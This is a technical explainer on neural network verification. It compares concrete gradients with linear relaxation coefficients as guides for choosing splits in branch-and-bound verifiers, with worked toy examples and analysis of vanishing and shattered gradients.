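# Gradients and linear relaxation coefficients as guides for splitting in neural network verification

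## How a verifier splits a problem it cannot prove in one step

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, for instance that no small change to a photograph will alter the label an image classifier gives it. Testing cannot prove this, because the set is effectively infinite. A verifier is a program that attempts the proof. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. They call it complete if it also never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist.

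When one calculation over the whole set of inputs is too crude to give a proof, many complete verifiers split the problem in two and try again on each part. A hard problem can take many thousands of splits, so choosing each one should take little computation. Two quantities can guide the choice: the ordinary gradient of the network, which measures how fast the output changes around one input, and the coefficients of the linear bounds that the verifier has already computed for the whole set.

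### Margins and unstable neurons

The networks considered here are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix and adds a bias, which gives every neuron a number z. In every layer except the last, the neuron then outputs max(0, z), which is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A neuron with positive z is active and outputs z, while one with negative z is inactive and outputs 0.

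The input region is the set of inputs under study. It is usually a box, with a lowest and a highest permitted value for each input. In image problems, each pixel may typically differ from its original value by at most some small ε. The property holds if a single number, the margin, stays above zero over the whole region. For a classifier, the margin can be the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label. If the requirement is that an output y stays above −5, the margin is y + 5. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) shows how to put properties with several "and" and "or" clauses into the same form by adding a few layers to the end of the network. Verification then means finding the sign of the margin's minimum over the input region.

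Before it bounds the margin, the verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's z over the region. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries the input ranges forward one layer at a time. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active everywhere in the region, and if u ≤ 0, it is inactive everywhere. In both cases the neuron is stable and is linear over the region. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, because the bounds allow both states.

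Whether a neuron is unstable depends on the region, and a smaller region generally has fewer unstable neurons. If a region had none, the margin would be a linear function of the input, and its minimum over a box would be easy to find. The difficulty comes entirely from the unstable neurons, because N of them allow up to 2^N combinations of active and inactive states, too many to check one by one when N is large.

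### Replacing one ReLU by two lines

Verifiers avoid most of that enumeration by linear relaxation, which replaces each unstable ReLU with a line above it and a line below it over its input interval [l, u]. The upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and has slope u/(u − l). The lower line is αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. This line never rises above the ReLU, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

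The upper line and the two pieces of the ReLU enclose a triangle, which gives the triangle relaxation its name. A verifier that keeps both lower edges, with slopes 0 and 1, has to solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, to get a bound. With a single lower line, it can use a closed formula, which is much faster but gives a somewhat looser bound.

Relaxation error is the distance between the neuron's true output and the line used in its place. For the upper line, it is zero at both ends of the interval and largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). The width of the interval is therefore a poor guide to the error at a given point. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives the example of one neuron with range [−2, 18] and upper line 0.9z + 1.8, and another with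 range [−4, 4] and upper line 0.5z + 2. At an input where the first neuron has z = 8 and the second has z = 0, the error is 1 for the wide neuron and 2 for the narrow one.

To get a safe lower bound on the margin, the verifier must replace a neuron's output with the lower line if a larger output raises the margin, and with the upper line if a larger output reduces it. Repeating this substitution layer by layer gives one linear function of the input that lies below the margin everywhere in the region.

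### Branch and bound

That linear function is often too low to prove anything at the first attempt, so the verifier then searches using branch and bound. Bunel and colleagues showed that several seemingly different verifiers were special cases of this method, which remains the standard. The winner of the field's 2026 annual competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

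The search keeps a list of open problems, which at the start holds only the original one. For each problem it takes from the list, it does the following:

1. Bound: compute the linear lower bound on the margin over the region.
2. Check: if the minimum of that bound is above zero, the property holds there and the problem is closed.
3. Test: otherwise, find the worst point, the input at which the linear bound is lowest, and run the real network on it. If the real margin is zero or negative, the property is false and the search ends. If it is positive, the worst point is only a spurious counterexample, a product of relaxation error.
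4. Split: cut the problem into two and put both parts on the list.

If the list is empty, the property holds everywhere. Step 3 takes very little computation when the region is a box, because the verifier just sets each input to the bottom of its range if its coefficient in the linear bound is positive and to the top if it is negative.

*Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) includes a toy network small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1]. It has two hidden neurons, with z₁ = 2x₁ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its output is −max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂). Suppose the output must stay below 0.55 (Swisa and Katz examine a different property). The margin is then 0.55 + max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂).

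Both neurons are unstable, with ranges [−2, 2] and [−2, 1]. The first raises the margin, so the bound uses its lower line, which is zero when its slope α is 0. The second reduces the margin, so the bound uses its upper line, (z₂ + 2)/3. With α = 0, the resulting linear function has a minimum of −0.45, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The real margin there is 1.55, so this point is a spurious counterexample. The best lower slope, α = 1/6, raises the minimum only to about −0.12, which is still negative, so the verifier has to split.

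Suppose the verifier splits on the first neuron. In the inactive case, x₁ is at most 0, which makes the second neuron inactive too, and the margin is exactly 0.55. In the active case, x₁ lies in [0, 1], the range of z₂ shrinks to [−1, 1], and the new upper line gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.05 + 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is never less than 0.05. The margin is positive in both cases, so the proof is complete. Halving the range of x₂ instead would prove only the half with x₂ above 0.5. In the other half, the lower bound is −0.05 even with the best lower slope.

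### Splitting inputs and splitting neurons

The example contains both kinds of split that verifiers use. An input split halves the range of one input. It is simple to apply and lets the verifier tighten the bounds of every neuron in every layer, but it becomes impractical when the network has many inputs. Halving each of five inputs once gives 32 boxes, which is manageable, but a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each of those once would give 2^3,072 boxes, which is too many to check.

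A neuron split treats the active and inactive states of one unstable neuron as separate problems. The neuron is linear in each, so its own relaxation error disappears, and the bounds of neurons in later layers usually improve as well. Bounds in earlier layers are harder to tighten this way, as Bunel and colleagues point out, and the verifier has to detect combinations of fixed neurons that are impossible for any input. Neuron splits are still worthwhile for image networks. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, cite earlier experiments by Bunel's group and report that input splits work better only on small networks with few inputs. Some verifiers use both kinds of split. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in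 *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

### Why the choice matters and why verifiers estimate it

A split that does not improve the bound replaces one problem with two that are just as hard. Ten such splits in a row along every branch turn one open problem into 1,024. Lu and Kumar point out that the two new problems usually resemble their parent, so a rule that chose badly once will probably choose badly again on both.

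The choice of splitting rule can substantially change how much work a verifier does, even when everything else is fixed. Lu and Kumar trained a second neural network to choose the splits and compared it with the best hand-designed rule of the time, using the same bounding method for both. On properties of medium difficulty, verification took an average of 583 branches with the learned rule and 1,405 with the hand-designed one. Swisa and Katz ran one solver with several splitting rules on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. With a limit of one hour per query, the solver timed out on 27 queries with one standard rule and on 63 with another.

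A verifier can choose a good split by trying every candidate, computing the bounds of both resulting problems, and keeping the split that improves them most. This method, called strong branching, tends to need few splits, but each decision is very slow. In one of Lu and Kumar's image networks, which has 3,172 ReLU neurons, a typical problem had about 1,300 unstable ones. Testing roughly 140 of them, with two linear programs per neuron, took around 200 seconds. At that rate, testing them all would take about half an hour for a single split, and the search needs hundreds of splits. Computing bounds by closed formula on a graphics processor is far faster than solving linear programs, but the verifier would still have to compute two bounds per candidate.

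Verifiers therefore rank the candidates by a score, which is roughly

score = sensitivity × size of the error that the split removes.

Sensitivity here means how much the margin, or the bound on it, moves when the neuron's output changes by one unit. For an input split, the width of the input's range replaces the error. Both factors are necessary because an error does little harm if it is tiny or if the neuron has almost no influence on the margin.

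Some verifiers use the score only to shortlist neurons. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the leading rule in α,β-CROWN, which preselects neurons by a quick-to-compute score and then simulates one split on each before choosing. A neuron that the score ranks too low is still never tested. The error is easy to compute because l and u determine both the upper line and its largest gap. The sensitivity is harder to determine, and the concrete gradient (the derivative of the real network at one input) and the relaxation coefficient (the weight that the linear bound gives to an input or neuron) are competing measures of it.

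### The test networks

Which signal works better may depend on the depth of the network, so the exact size of the standard test networks matters. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft. The safeNLP benchmark has two networks that classify sentences, one trained on questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and the other on medical queries. Each takes 30 numbers that encode a sentence. Kaulen and colleagues give the architectures of both benchmarks.

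Lu and Kumar introduced three image classifiers, Base, Wide and Deep, and trained them to resist small perturbations. The classifiers label images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. For each test image, Lu and Kumar picked one wrong label at random, and the verifier had to prove that the correct label scores higher than the wrong one for every permitted change to the pixels. They tuned the size of the permitted change to make the proofs hard.

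| Network | Inputs | Hidden ReLU layers | Neurons in each hidden layer | ReLU neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 | 50 in each | 300 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 1 | 128 | 128 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 3,072 | 3 | 2,048; 1,024; 100 | 3,172 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 3,072 | 3 | 4,096; 2,048; 100 | 6,244 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 3,072 | 5 | 2,048; 2,048; 2,048; 512; 100 | 6,756 |

*Fast and Complete* (2020) gives Deep 3,756 ReLU neurons, but Lu and Kumar give 6,756, as does *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025). The layer specifications in Lu and Kumar's appendix confirm the larger count. Deep has four convolutional layers of eight filters each, the first three producing 16 by 16 grids and the fourth an 8 by 8 grid, followed by a layer of 100 neurons, for a total of 6,756. The final layer of ten units, which produces the label scores,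 has no ReLU.

Deep has five ReLU layers, while Base and Wide have three and the tiny ACAS Xu networks have six. The 2025 competition also included image classifiers with 17 and 19 convolutional layers, so Deep is deep only by comparison with Base and Wide. Deep and Wide have nearly the same number of neurons, so a difference between their results is more likely to reflect depth, or the width of individual layers, than total size.

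## Three ways a gradient can mislead in a deep ReLU network

Li and colleagues tested a splitting rule based on concrete gradients. It performed badly, and they attributed this to backpropagated signals that are "prone to vanishing or noise" in deep networks. That phrase covers three problems, since a gradient can be very small, be exactly zero, or change abruptly from one input to the next. These problems have different causes and distort a ranking of candidate splits to different degrees.

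### The gradient as a product of weights and gates

A ReLU neuron in effect multiplies z by a gate, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping into the Black Box*, uses this fact to write a whole ReLU network as a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices of gates. Let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be the weight matrices of three hidden layers, let c be the row of weights that turns the last hidden layer into the margin, and let G₁, G₂ and G₃ hold the gates at an input x. The concrete gradient of the margin at x is then

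c G₃ W₃ G₂ W₂ G₁ W₁.

Each layer adds another pair of matrices to the product. The biases do not appear in it, although they help determine which gates are open. A relaxation coefficient comes from a similar product, in which the gates can also take values between 0 and 1.

Backpropagation works through the product from left to right, so a single pass gives the sensitivity of the margin to every neuron as well as to every input. Stopping just after W₂ gives the derivatives with respect to the outputs of the first hidden layer. Multiplying by G₁ as well gives the derivatives with respect to those neurons' inputs, the z values. The two differ only by each neuron's own gate, so an inactive neuron always scores zero with the second but can have a nonzero score with the first.

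Multiplying out the matrices turns each entry of the gradient into a sum over paths from one input to the output, each passing through one neuron in every hidden layer. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active, and nothing otherwise. An ACAS Xu network, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, has 50⁶ paths from each input to each output, or about 15.6 billion. If half the neurons in every hidden layer are active, one path in 64 contributes.

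The weights are the same for every input, so the gradient can change only when a gate changes. The inputs that share one setting of all the gates form a linear piece, on which the gradient is constant. The toy network from the previous section has the margin 0.55 + max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂), with z₁ = 2x₁ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its input region contains three pieces:

| Part of the region | Share of the region | Active neurons | Gradient for x₁ and x₂ | Derivative for z₁ and z₂ |
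|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ below 0 | 1/2 | none | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| x₁ between 0 and x₂ | 1/4 | first | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| x₁ above x₂ | 1/4 | both | 1 and 1 | 1 and −1 |

Halving the range of x₁ is the better input split here because it makes the same cut as splitting the first neuron. At the worst point, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the gradient leads to the right choice because the two derivatives are equal and x₁ has the wider range. At any point with x₁ below 0, the gradient gives no guidance.

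At the centre of the region (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0.5), z₁ is exactly 0, where the ReLU has no derivative. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that the right value to use for the ReLU's derivative at 0 is unclear. If the software uses 0, both inputs get a derivative of 0, and if it uses 1, x₁ gets a derivative of 2. A verifier that always took its gradient at the centre of the box would depend on this convention.

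### Gradients that shrink or grow with depth

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one weight matrix and one set of gates per layer, so modest changes at each layer compound. Suppose every layer has n neurons, the weights are random with mean zero and variance v, and half the gates are open. Each layer then multiplies the squared gradient by nv/2 on average. If v is 1/n, this factor is 1/2, and 50 layers shrink the gradient about 33 million times. If v is 4/n, the gradient grows by the same factor. These are the vanishing and exploding gradients known from training, where a weight with a tiny or enormous gradient is hard to adjust. He initialisation, named after Kaiming He, starts training with v = 2/n, which makes nv/2 equal to 1.

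The most extreme examples of vanishing gradients often use sigmoid neurons rather than ReLUs. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) has an example with 30 layers of sigmoid neurons, in which the gradient at the first layer is 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁹ times the gradient at the last. The sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped function whose slope never exceeds 1/4, so the slopes alone multiply to at most about 10⁻¹⁸ over 30 layers. An active ReLU has a slope of 1, so it doesn't shrink the gradient. With skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the ratio in the same example is about 1.05.

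Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, worked out how much of the problem remains in ReLU networks with He initialisation. The theorems cover only fully connected networks with random weights, before any training, and one fixed input at a time. The average squared derivative of an output with respect to an input is 1/n₀ at any depth, where n₀ is the number of inputs. The average fourth power, however, grows exponentially with

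S = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …,

the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden layers' widths. It is at least 2e^(S/2)/n₀², and an upper bound has the same form with larger constants. A deep, narrow network therefore has the same average squared gradient as a shallow one, but the average conceals many small gradients and a few very large ones.

Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, found the approximate shape of this distribution, again for random weights. They studied how much the layers stretch a small step in the input. The squared stretch, scaled to average 1, is distributed roughly as e^Z, where Z is normal with mean −5S/2 and variance 5S (non-Gaussian weights add a small correction). The median squared stretch is then e^(−5S/2), which falls as S grows even though the average stays at 1.

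The predicted shrinkage is mild for networks of the size that verifiers usually handle. Six layers of 50 neurons, as in ACAS Xu, give S = 0.12 and, after taking the square root, a median stretch of 0.86. Even 50 such layers give a median stretch of 0.29. The CIFAR-10 Deep network is convolutional, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. Using the number of neurons in each layer as the width gives S = 0.013. Hanin expects similar behaviour in convolutional networks whose number of filters grows with depth, which suggests that filters may be the better measure of width. Using Deep's eight filters per convolutional layer gives S = 0.51 and a median stretch of 0.53. These figures are rough, and training changes the weights, but they do not suggest that five or six ReLU layers are enough to make a gradient vanish.

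#### Why shrinkage leaves some rankings unchanged

A small gradient is also less of a problem for a verifier than for training, because the verifier only has to pick the candidate with the highest score. If depth shrinks the derivatives for five inputs by the same factor of 10¹⁹, their scores shrink by that factor too and their order stays the same. Rounding does not change the order either, since floating-point numbers keep the same relative precision until they approach the smallest size the format can store, around 10⁻³⁸ for 32-bit numbers.

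This argument requires the shrinkage to be common to all the inputs, and the product formula shows why much of it is. Each input's derivative is the same row vector, c G₃ W₃ G₂ W₂ G₁, multiplied by that input's column of W₁. If the row vector becomes shorter without changing direction, all the derivatives shrink by the same factor.

The argument can be made more exact for random networks. The gates at a given input depend on the weights of all the layers before them, so the shared vector and W₁ are not independent. Hanin and Nica get around this with a symmetry. Reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming weights gives an equally likely network in which that neuron's gate has the opposite value. They use this to prove that the gates behave like independent, fair coin flips. So if W₁ has Gaussian entries, each input's derivative behaves like an independent Gaussian number multiplied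 by the length of the shared vector. Adding layers changes that length but does not make the inputs any harder to rank at that point.

A second theorem by Hanin does not contradict this, although it shows that the expected variance among the squared derivatives within a single random network also grows exponentially with S. This variance involves fourth powers, so an occasional very large shared factor is enough to produce the growth. In the Gaussian case, dividing all the derivatives by their common factor removes the effect.

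The argument fails for neurons in different layers, because they do not share all their later factors. In the network above with v = 1/n, a derivative shrinks on average by a factor of about 1.4 per layer, or 4 over four layers. A neuron in the first layer would therefore typically need four times the relaxation error of a neuron in the fifth layer to get the same score. With exploding gradients, the earlier neuron would typically need less relaxation error than the later one.

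The shrunken derivative may still be correct, since a small change in the early neuron's output may really have less effect on the margin at that input. But the score leaves out the tighter bounds that fixing an early neuron brings in later layers, so it undervalues early neurons, and a shrinking gradient makes this worse. Rescaling each layer's derivatives to the same average size would remove the bias against early layers, but it would also discard any real difference in influence between layers. Differences in derivative size between layers can therefore distort the choice of a neuron split but not, by themselves, the choice of an input split.

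### Exact zeros at inactive neurons

The gradient through an inactive ReLU is zero. If the verifier measures sensitivity by the derivative with respect to z, every neuron that is inactive at the chosen point gets a sensitivity of zero and therefore a score of zero, however large its relaxation error. Li and colleagues call such places dead zones. Zero is the right score for a neuron that is inactive throughout the region, because the neuron is stable and splitting it would achieve nothing. But an unstable neuron may be active elsewhere in the region, and a derivative taken where it is inactive doesn't reflect that.

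The neuron with range [−4, 4] from the previous section shows how arbitrary the result can be. Its upper line, 0.5z + 2, lies 1.95 above the true output at both z = 0.1 and z = −0.1, but the gate is 1 at z = 0.1 and 0 at z = −0.1. A tiny change in the input can thus take the neuron's score from its full value to zero while the error stays the same. This can happen close to z = 0, where a split would remove the most error.

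Such zeros may be common. In a random network with symmetric weights, each neuron is inactive at a given input with probability one half. Lu and Kumar's Base network had about 1,300 unstable neurons in a typical problem. If half of them were inactive at the chosen point, about 650 candidates would score zero. The true share could be quite different, because Base is a trained network and its unstable neurons are not a random sample.

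The verifier can avoid much of this problem by using the derivative with respect to the neuron's output, which leaves out the neuron's own gate. In the toy network, these derivatives are 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second at every input, even where both neurons are inactive. In the last hidden layer of any ReLU network, this derivative is also constant, because it equals the neuron's weight in c. In networks with a single hidden layer, such as the safeNLP networks, this gradient is therefore the same at every input and has no dead zones.

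In earlier layers, the derivative with respect to an output can still be zero if closed gates block every path from the neuron to the margin. Under the coin-flip model, the chance that all 50 gates in an ACAS Xu layer are closed is about 10⁻¹⁵. A convolutional neuron feeds only a small patch of the next layer, so its paths are more likely to all be blocked, though this is still uncommon if the patch has many neurons. The dead-zone objection, though strong against derivatives with respect to z, is therefore much weaker against derivatives with respect to outputs.

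A gradient can also mislead when inactive ReLUs block only some of a neuron's paths to the output. In a random network, a path through five later layers is open at a given input with probability 1/32, so the neuron's derivative reflects about 3% of its paths. A different set may be open at another point in the region.

### Gradients that jump between linear pieces

A gradient describes only the linear piece that contains the chosen point. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) illustrates this with a network of three hidden neurons whose input space divides into five pieces. A search that follows the gradient to find a better input can step into a neighbouring piece, where moving in the same direction makes the result worse. A verifier can be misled in a similar way when it measures the gradient at one point and uses it to decide how to split the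 whole region. Some verifiers reduce this risk by computing a gradient bound, an interval that contains the gradient at every point of the region.

The best-known study of how depth affects this variation is *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, by Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017). They began with networks that had one input, one output, 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer and random weights. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, so neighbouring inputs were about 0.016 apart.

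With one hidden layer, gradients at neighbouring inputs were similar. In this case the gradient is the sum of the active neurons' output weights. Moving the input slightly to the right activates perhaps one more neuron, which adds one small random weight to the sum. The gradient therefore follows a random walk and resembles brown noise. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before. Balduzzi and colleagues call this loss of structure shattering.

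#### Why correlation falls with depth

Their explanation rests on counting paths. Let each of L layers have N neurons, and give the weights the He variance of 2/N. Suppose that at any one input half the neurons in each layer are active, and that for any two inputs a quarter are active at both. There are N^L paths in total, of which (N/2)^L are open at one input. The squared weight of a path averages (2/N)^L, so the variance of the gradient is

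(N/2)^L × (2/N)^L = 1.

Depth leaves the size of the gradient unchanged on average. Only paths open at both inputs contribute to the covariance, because the weights of different random paths are uncorrelated. There are (N/4)^L of these, which makes the covariance, and here also the correlation,

(N/4)^L × (2/N)^L = 1/2^L.

Each additional layer halves the correlation between the gradients at the two inputs, so shattering can be severe even in a network where gradients neither vanish nor explode.

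Skip connections slow the loss of correlation because some paths bypass a layer and its gates. Each layer then multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + 1/2, so it multiplies the correlation by 3/4. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales signals to a standard mean and variance, makes the correlation fall much more slowly. The signal carried by the skip connections builds up with depth, so each new layer has a smaller relative effect. Multiplying each layer's correction by a small constant, such as 0.1, weakens that effect further. The correlation then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth.

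The formulas of Balduzzi and colleagues give the following correlations between the gradients at two typical inputs:

| Layers | No skip connections | Skip connections only | Skip connections and batch normalisation, constant 1 | Skip connections and batch normalisation, constant 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
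| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.11 | 0.71 |

They found the same pattern in convolutional networks of 2, 4, 10, 24 and 50 layers with random weights, using batches of 256 images from CIFAR-10. Without skip connections, the gradients at different images quickly lost their common structure as depth increased. The average gradient over a batch also shrank, because unrelated gradients partly cancel when added. Variation among gradients can therefore be mistaken for vanishing gradients, since the average can be close to zero even when each gradient has a normal size.

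All these results hold at random initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. In their measurements, the assumption about shared active neurons held on average in networks with batch normalisation. Without batch normalisation, however, the share of neurons active at both inputs rose with depth, and by layer 50 most neurons were either always active or always inactive. Gates that never change cannot shatter a gradient, so 1/2^L probably exaggerates the effect in plain networks without batch normalisation.

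#### What this implies for a small region

A verifier usually works on one region, often made up of tiny changes to a single image, and two points in such a region share many more gates than two unrelated images do. If half the neurons are active at each point, and a fraction r of those active at one are also active at the other, the path count gives a correlation of r^L. For five layers, the correlation is 0.03 when r is 0.5, as in the table, 0.77 when r is 0.95, and 0.95 when r is 0.99.

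Only unstable neurons can have different gates at different points of the region. In the typical Base problem, about 1,870 of the 3,172 neurons were stable, so at least 59% of the gates were the same throughout the region. The true share may be larger, since the bounds that mark a neuron as unstable are often too wide. As the search continues, the regions shrink and more neurons become stable, so the gradient at one point should become a better guide to the rest of the region. It is least reliable near the start of the search, where a poor split affects every problem that descends from it.

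Splitting scores use the absolute size of a derivative, which agrees less between points than the correlation suggests. If the derivatives at two points follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and correlation 0.77, their squares have a correlation of only about 0.6. However, a random network is not designed to make some inputs more important than others. In a trained network, one input may have large weights and matter almost everywhere, so its derivative could change sign from piece to piece and still rank first in absolute size.

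### Measurements on trained networks

Gradients still jump after training. *SmoothGrad* (2017) plots the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values along a short line from a photograph to a second image that looks the same to a human. The trained classifier labels every image on the line correctly, yet the derivatives fluctuate strongly. Each derivative is plotted as a fraction of the largest entry in the gradient, so the fluctuations reflect changes in the relative importance of the inputs, which would disturb a ranking. This is one example, and it does not show whether a deeper classifier's gradients would fluctuate more.

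Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues provide more systematic evidence in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025). They replaced the ReLU with a version whose corner is rounded off, then trained networks that differed only in how sharp the corner was. They used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and the photograph collection Imagenette at two image sizes, with ten training runs for each. As the corner approached that of a true ReLU, the gradient became grainier, with more abrupt differences between nearby pixels. This supports the view that hard gates cause much of the noise in trained networks. But graininess within one gradient differs from disagreement between gradients at two inputs. They link graininess mathematically to sharp changes in the network's output by assuming that nearby pixels are strongly correlated, which suits photographs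 better than the five flight measurements of ACAS Xu. The comparison also keeps the architecture fixed, so it does not isolate the effect of depth.

Satkiewicz took three image classifiers already trained on ImageNet photos and, without retraining them, replaced the hard gates in the backward pass with soft ones that depend on how strongly each neuron is excited. The resulting gradients picked out recognisable features of the objects in the images. Satkiewicz argues that soft gates suppress paths that are barely open and partly restore those that a single weak neuron blocks, which makes the gradient less sensitive to noise between neighbouring linear pieces. The evidence is mostly visual, and gradients that give clearer pictures may not be better guides to splitting.

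The most recent measurements of gradient size are for the training loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, rather than for the margin. *Quantifying Depth Sufficiency in Residual Neural Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured loss gradients in trained networks with skip connections, including image classifiers of different depths trained on CIFAR-10. The largest gradient for an individual example fell towards a low level as the networks became deeper. With the usual loss for classifiers, however, the gradient approaches zero whenever the network is confident and correct, even if the margin still responds strongly to the input. The decline may therefore partly reflect how well the deeper networks fit their data, and it does not establish that the gradient of the margin vanishes.

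## How linear relaxation coefficients are computed

A verifier computes relaxation coefficients in a backward pass from the margin to the inputs, using the same weight matrices as a gradient computation. The only difference is that each gate depends on the range [l, u] of the neuron's z over the whole region, rather than on the neuron's state at one input.

### The backward pass

Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced the procedure as CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) to certify how far an input can move before a classifier might change its label. Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). DeepPoly comes from program analysis and uses different notation, but *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that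 the two methods give numerically identical bounds.

The pass carries out the layer-by-layer substitution outlined in the first section:

1. Start at the last hidden layer. The margin is a weighted sum of this layer's outputs plus a constant, so the coefficients on these outputs are the weights in the row c.
2. Replace each unstable neuron's output with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. Multiplying the coefficient by the slope of the line gives the coefficient on the neuron's input, z. The upper line also adds the coefficient times −ul/(u − l) to the constant.
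3. Replace each z with the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, plus the bias. Multiplying the row of coefficients by the weight matrix gives the coefficients on those outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.

*Certified but Private* (2026) describes CROWN as this alternation between relaxing the neurons and substituting the weights. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) gives the same sign rule for DeepPoly. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, using different pairs of lines.

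For three hidden layers, the coefficients on the inputs are

c D₃ W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,

where each diagonal matrix D holds the slopes chosen in step 2. This is the gradient formula from the previous section with D in place of G. The verifier has to work backwards because it cannot choose a neuron's line until it knows the sign of that neuron's coefficient, which depends on all the later layers. The sign that matters is the one in the linear function built so far. The neuron's real effect on the margin may have the opposite sign at some inputs.

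### Where the ranges come from

Step 2 requires l and u for every unstable neuron. Interval arithmetic can supply them, but its errors grow quickly from layer to layer. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) gives an example with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and random weights. Over a small input region, the true values of one output lay between 1.81 and 1.85. Bounding each layer separately gave a range from −11.68 to 13.47, while the paper's linear relaxation closely followed the true set of outputs.

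CROWN therefore applies the backward pass to the hidden neurons too. It treats a neuron's z as the margin to get l, and does the same with −z to get u. It works through the layers in order because each layer's bounds determine which neurons are stable and which lines the later layers use (*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, 2026).

Most of the computation goes into finding the ranges of the hidden neurons. In an ACAS Xu network, the ranges in the first hidden layer follow directly from the input box. The other five layers have 250 neurons, which need 500 linear bounds, and the margin needs only one more. For a network with m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues say the whole computation takes on the order of m²n³ operations. In their experiments, it took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

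### Coefficients on outputs and on inputs

Each hidden neuron has one relaxation coefficient on its output, before step 2 applies the gate, and another on its input z, afterwards. The difference matters for splitting, and published notation makes the two easy to confuse. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses A for the coefficients on outputs, while the main symbol in CROWN stands for the coefficients on inputs.

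| Source | Coefficient on the output | Coefficient on the input z |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Ω⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ | Ω⁽ᵏ⁾ |
| Wang and colleagues | A⁽ⁱ⁾ | A⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾, before any splits |
| Wong and Kolter, with signs reversed | ν̂ᵢ | νᵢ |

Li and colleagues describe their abstract sensitivity, |A|, as the dependence of the output on z. But their rule uses the sign of A to choose between the upper and lower lines, which is what the coefficient on the neuron's output does.

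The output coefficient is the natural multiplier for relaxation error. At any input x in the region, replacing one neuron's output with its line lowers the total by the size of the neuron's output coefficient times the error at x. Substituting the weights is exact and lowers nothing. Adding up all the replacements gives

margin(x) − linear bound(x) = sum over all unstable neurons of |A| × e(x),

where A is the coefficient on the neuron's output and e(x) is the distance between the neuron's true output at x and the line used for it. This equation is exact at any depth. It accounts for the whole gap between the real margin and the bound, neuron by neuron. It does not predict how far a split will raise the bound, because a split also changes the lines of other neurons and can move the worst point.

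The input coefficient has a weakness similar to the dead zones of gradients. If a neuron's output coefficient is positive and the verifier sets the lower slope to 0, the input coefficient is exactly 0, even though the lower line may be far from the true output. The neuron's own gate does not affect its output coefficient.

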